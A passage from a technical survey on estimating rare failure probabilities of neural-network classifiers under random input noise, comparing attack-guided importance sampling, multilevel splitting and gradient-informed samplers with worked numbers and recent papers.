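In the curved example, an attack that finds only (0.25, 0.612) leads to a proposal centred on the upper failure region. Fewer than one draw in a billion then fails in the lower half of the plane. A run of 10,000 samples will typically give an estimate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with an apparent error of about 2%, and nothing in the samples will show that the other half is missing.

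The estimator is still unbiased, but only because of draws that almost never happen. A failing sample at the lower nearest point would have a weight of 270 million. One such draw would raise the average over 10,000 samples to 27,000, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Bai and colleagues describe the same problem for two failure regions at nearly equal distances, where a rare sample from the second region makes the relative error increase sharply.

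Mixing some unshifted noise into the proposal prevents very large importance weights. If a tenth of the draws come from the original noise distribution, no weight can exceed 10. But a run will still rarely sample the region that the shifted noise misses, so the typical estimate stays too low.

The remedy is to find every important point and divide the samples among them. Bai and colleagues do this with an exact search. After finding the nearest failure point, they take the flat surface through it that is perpendicular to the line from the origin, exclude everything beyond that surface, and search for the nearest failure in what remains. They repeat this until no failures are left. In the curved example, the surface at the upper point doesn't exclude the lower one, so the second search finds it. Bai and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed doesn't grow exponentially as failures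 become rarer. Each search is a mixed-integer program, like those used for Marro and Lombardi's exact distances, so it has the same difficulty with large networks.

Hammond and colleagues instead exclude a small sphere around each point and enlarge it until the search jumps to a different point. They stop when the next point is less than 1% as probable as the first. For normal noise and a first point at 4 units, the search stops at about 5.0 units. One more failure region with a flat boundary at that distance would increase p by 0.8%, and a hundred would nearly double it. On a problem with seven uncertain values and 15 failure conditions, the search took 170 seconds and the sampling took six. They warn that an ordinary gradient search may miss the best point, which leads to underestimates. Their guarantee against this requires failure conditions written as polynomials, so it does not cover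 neural networks.

On larger networks, restarts and attacks aimed at different classes can find failure regions that a single attack misses, though without a guarantee. Repeating the sampling step from the same point cannot replace them, because every repeat misses the same region and the estimates agree despite the error.

### Adversarial attacks as the search method

*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to guide sampling towards vulnerable regions. It compares this method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which adjusts the proposal distribution over several rounds instead of using an attack to find a point. The paper reports accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

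They acknowledge that the method depends on the attack's effectiveness and cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet. Both limits are consistent with the arithmetic above: a weak attack returns a point with a large sideways error, and the penalty for a given error per pixel rises exponentially with the number of pixels. In the doctoral thesis *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, Tit (2024) also stresses that traditional reliability methods are hard to apply to high-dimensional data.

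Thales' software package *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) implements plain sampling, FORM and importance sampling for PyTorch networks. The last two require a search for the most probable failure point, and the user can choose a Newton method or a Foolbox attack for it. The package can also repeat each experiment to estimate its variance, but an evaluator who wants to detect a failure region that the search missed should change the search method between repeats.

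Importance sampling can work in high dimensions if the failure region is simple enough or the proposal is good enough. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) reports a more than 600-fold gain in efficiency when estimating the error rate of a traffic-sign classifier.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no attack. Webb and colleagues apply a version that approaches the failure region in stages:

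1. Draw N noisy copies of the input and compute each copy's margin.
2. Keep the tenth of the copies with the smallest margins. Their largest margin becomes the current level.
3. Duplicate the kept copies at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by M random steps, refusing any step that takes its margin back above the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a tenth or more of the copies fail, then multiply the shares kept at each stage by the final share of failures.

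A failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is the product of four stage probabilities of 0.1 and a final one of 0.32. None of these is small, so a moderate N is enough to estimate each one. If the copies at every stage were independent, N = 10,000 per stage would give a relative error of about 6% for this failure probability and 10% for p = 10⁻¹².

The random moves account for almost all the computation. The table gives approximate numbers of forward passes for a flat boundary. For splitting, it uses the settings that Webb and colleagues chose (N = 10,000 and M = 1,000). The other rows are for a relative error of 10%. The importance-sampling rows exclude the attack, which takes a few hundred passes.

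| Method | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.2 million | 100 trillion |
| Importance sampling, nearest boundary point | 450 | 810 |
| Importance sampling, boundary point 20% too far away | 630,000 | 2.6 trillion |
| Multilevel splitting | 50 million | 120 million |

Splitting with these settings takes more passes than plain sampling at the larger probability, but almost a million times fewer at the smaller one. It takes more passes than importance sampling with a perfect point, but at p = 10⁻¹² it takes far fewer than importance sampling with a poor one.

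Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small six-input network that predicts collisions between vehicles. Exact methods had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ samples per property found no violation for eight of the properties with the rarest violations, and so wrongly counted them as safe. A run of splitting took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. This comparison overstates splitting's speed advantage for common violations, because a property with a violation probability of 1% needs only 10,000 plain samples.

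On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. The CIFAR-100 network had about two million parameters, and each splitting estimate took five to fifteen minutes, compared with an hour for plain sampling. CIFAR-10 needed more random moves per stage than MNIST to reach comparable accuracy, and estimating rarer failures required even more.

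Splitting uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it. It can still miss an isolated failure region that the margin does not reveal, such as a narrow one surrounded by points with large margins. When no failure exists, the levels would approach the boundary forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero.

### Gradient-informed sampling

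Tit and colleagues keep the staged approach but use gradients to steer the moves. They replace the hard levels with a smooth preference. Let V(z) be the margin at z, or zero if z is already a failure. At each stage, the copies follow the noise distribution multiplied by

exp(−βV(z))

When β = 0, the distribution is the original noise, and as β grows, only failures keep any weight. The algorithm raises β in steps small enough that most copies remain useful. At each step it removes some of the copies with large margins and moves the rest in directions guided by the gradient. The product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate of p.

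The paper compares two gradient-informed versions of its algorithm with two methods that use only scores. One gradient-informed version uses Langevin moves (one gradient step plus noise), and the other uses Hamiltonian moves (several gradient steps in a row). The score-only methods are Webb and colleagues' splitting and a random-step version of the paper's algorithm. The paper measures computation in model calls and counts each gradient as two.

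The first test is a linear model, where p is known exactly. At p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient-informed versions had smaller errors for small numbers of calls, but this advantage disappeared with more calls. At p = 10⁻¹², they were clearly more accurate at every number of calls. FORM would solve this test exactly with a single gradient, so the test checks the samplers but doesn't show that they are needed.

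The networks are a harder test. The noise is uniform between −ε and ε, and each experiment uses one image.

| Network | ε | Reference p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Splitting needed at least 500 moves per stage to reach the reference, Hamiltonian sampling 10 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Gradient-informed estimates varied less for the same number of calls |
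| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Both score-only methods gave estimates that were too low |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Splitting gave an estimate of zero, even with large settings |

The score-only methods again err by underestimating the probability of failure. With too few moves, the copies stay close to their originals and never reach most of the failure region. An evaluator who got an estimate of zero for ResNet18 would conclude that the network is safe at a noise level where it fails about once in 90 million draws.

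Plain sampling would need 9 billion passes to measure that probability to within 10%, while the gradient-informed runs used at most a few hundred thousand calls. They therefore work at a scale that attack-driven importance sampling cannot handle. However, the MNIST reference values come from long runs of Hamiltonian sampling itself, so a region that this method always misses would not show up as an error.

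The simpler Langevin moves did as well as the Hamiltonian ones, or slightly better. Masked gradients would remove the advantage of both. Each proposed move must still pass an acceptance test that keeps the target distribution correct, so a bad gradient slows the sampler without changing its long-run estimate. In a short run, however, slow movement leads to the same low estimates as random steps.

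### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use the term probabilistic robustness for 1 − p, the chance that the noise does not change a prediction. *PRBench* (2025) proposes a standard benchmark for it. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) aims to estimate the risk conservatively when the noise distribution is unknown. Errors in the assumed distribution matter in practice, since a σ that was 20% too small distorted the estimate in the FORM example more than a 20% attack error did.

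In engineering, *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) builds the proposal from a surrogate instead of searching for a single point. The surrogate is a statistical model that takes little compute and is trained to locate the failure boundary. This approach therefore depends on the surrogate being accurate at the boundary rather than on a good attack.

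Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how much noise increases a network's mean squared error rather than how often noise changes the predicted label. Their measure treats the network as a black box and suggests an upper limit on that error, with high probability, for a given perturbation of the inputs. It suits networks that predict quantities, but an average error gives little information about failures that occur once in a million draws.

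Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train networks for probabilistic robustness directly. Because they regard it as generally intractable to compute, they maximise a lower bound on it instead. The bound contains a divergence between two distributions, but substituting the definitions reduces it to Markov's inequality:

p ≤ (average loss under the noise)/(smallest loss at any failure)

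When a classifier fails, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The probability of failure under the noise, p, is therefore at most the average loss divided by ln 2. Showing that p is at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would require an average loss of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. An average loss of 0.01, which is already low, shows only that p is at most about 1.4%. The bound is useful for guiding training but too loose to measure rare failures.

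The training method draws adversarial examples at random and gives less weight to those with higher loss. With a scaling constant of 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12, whereas ordinary adversarial training would weight them equally. Zhang and colleagues report that this consistently improves probabilistic robustness. They argue that ordinary adversarial training focuses too much on extreme cases that random noise seldom produces.
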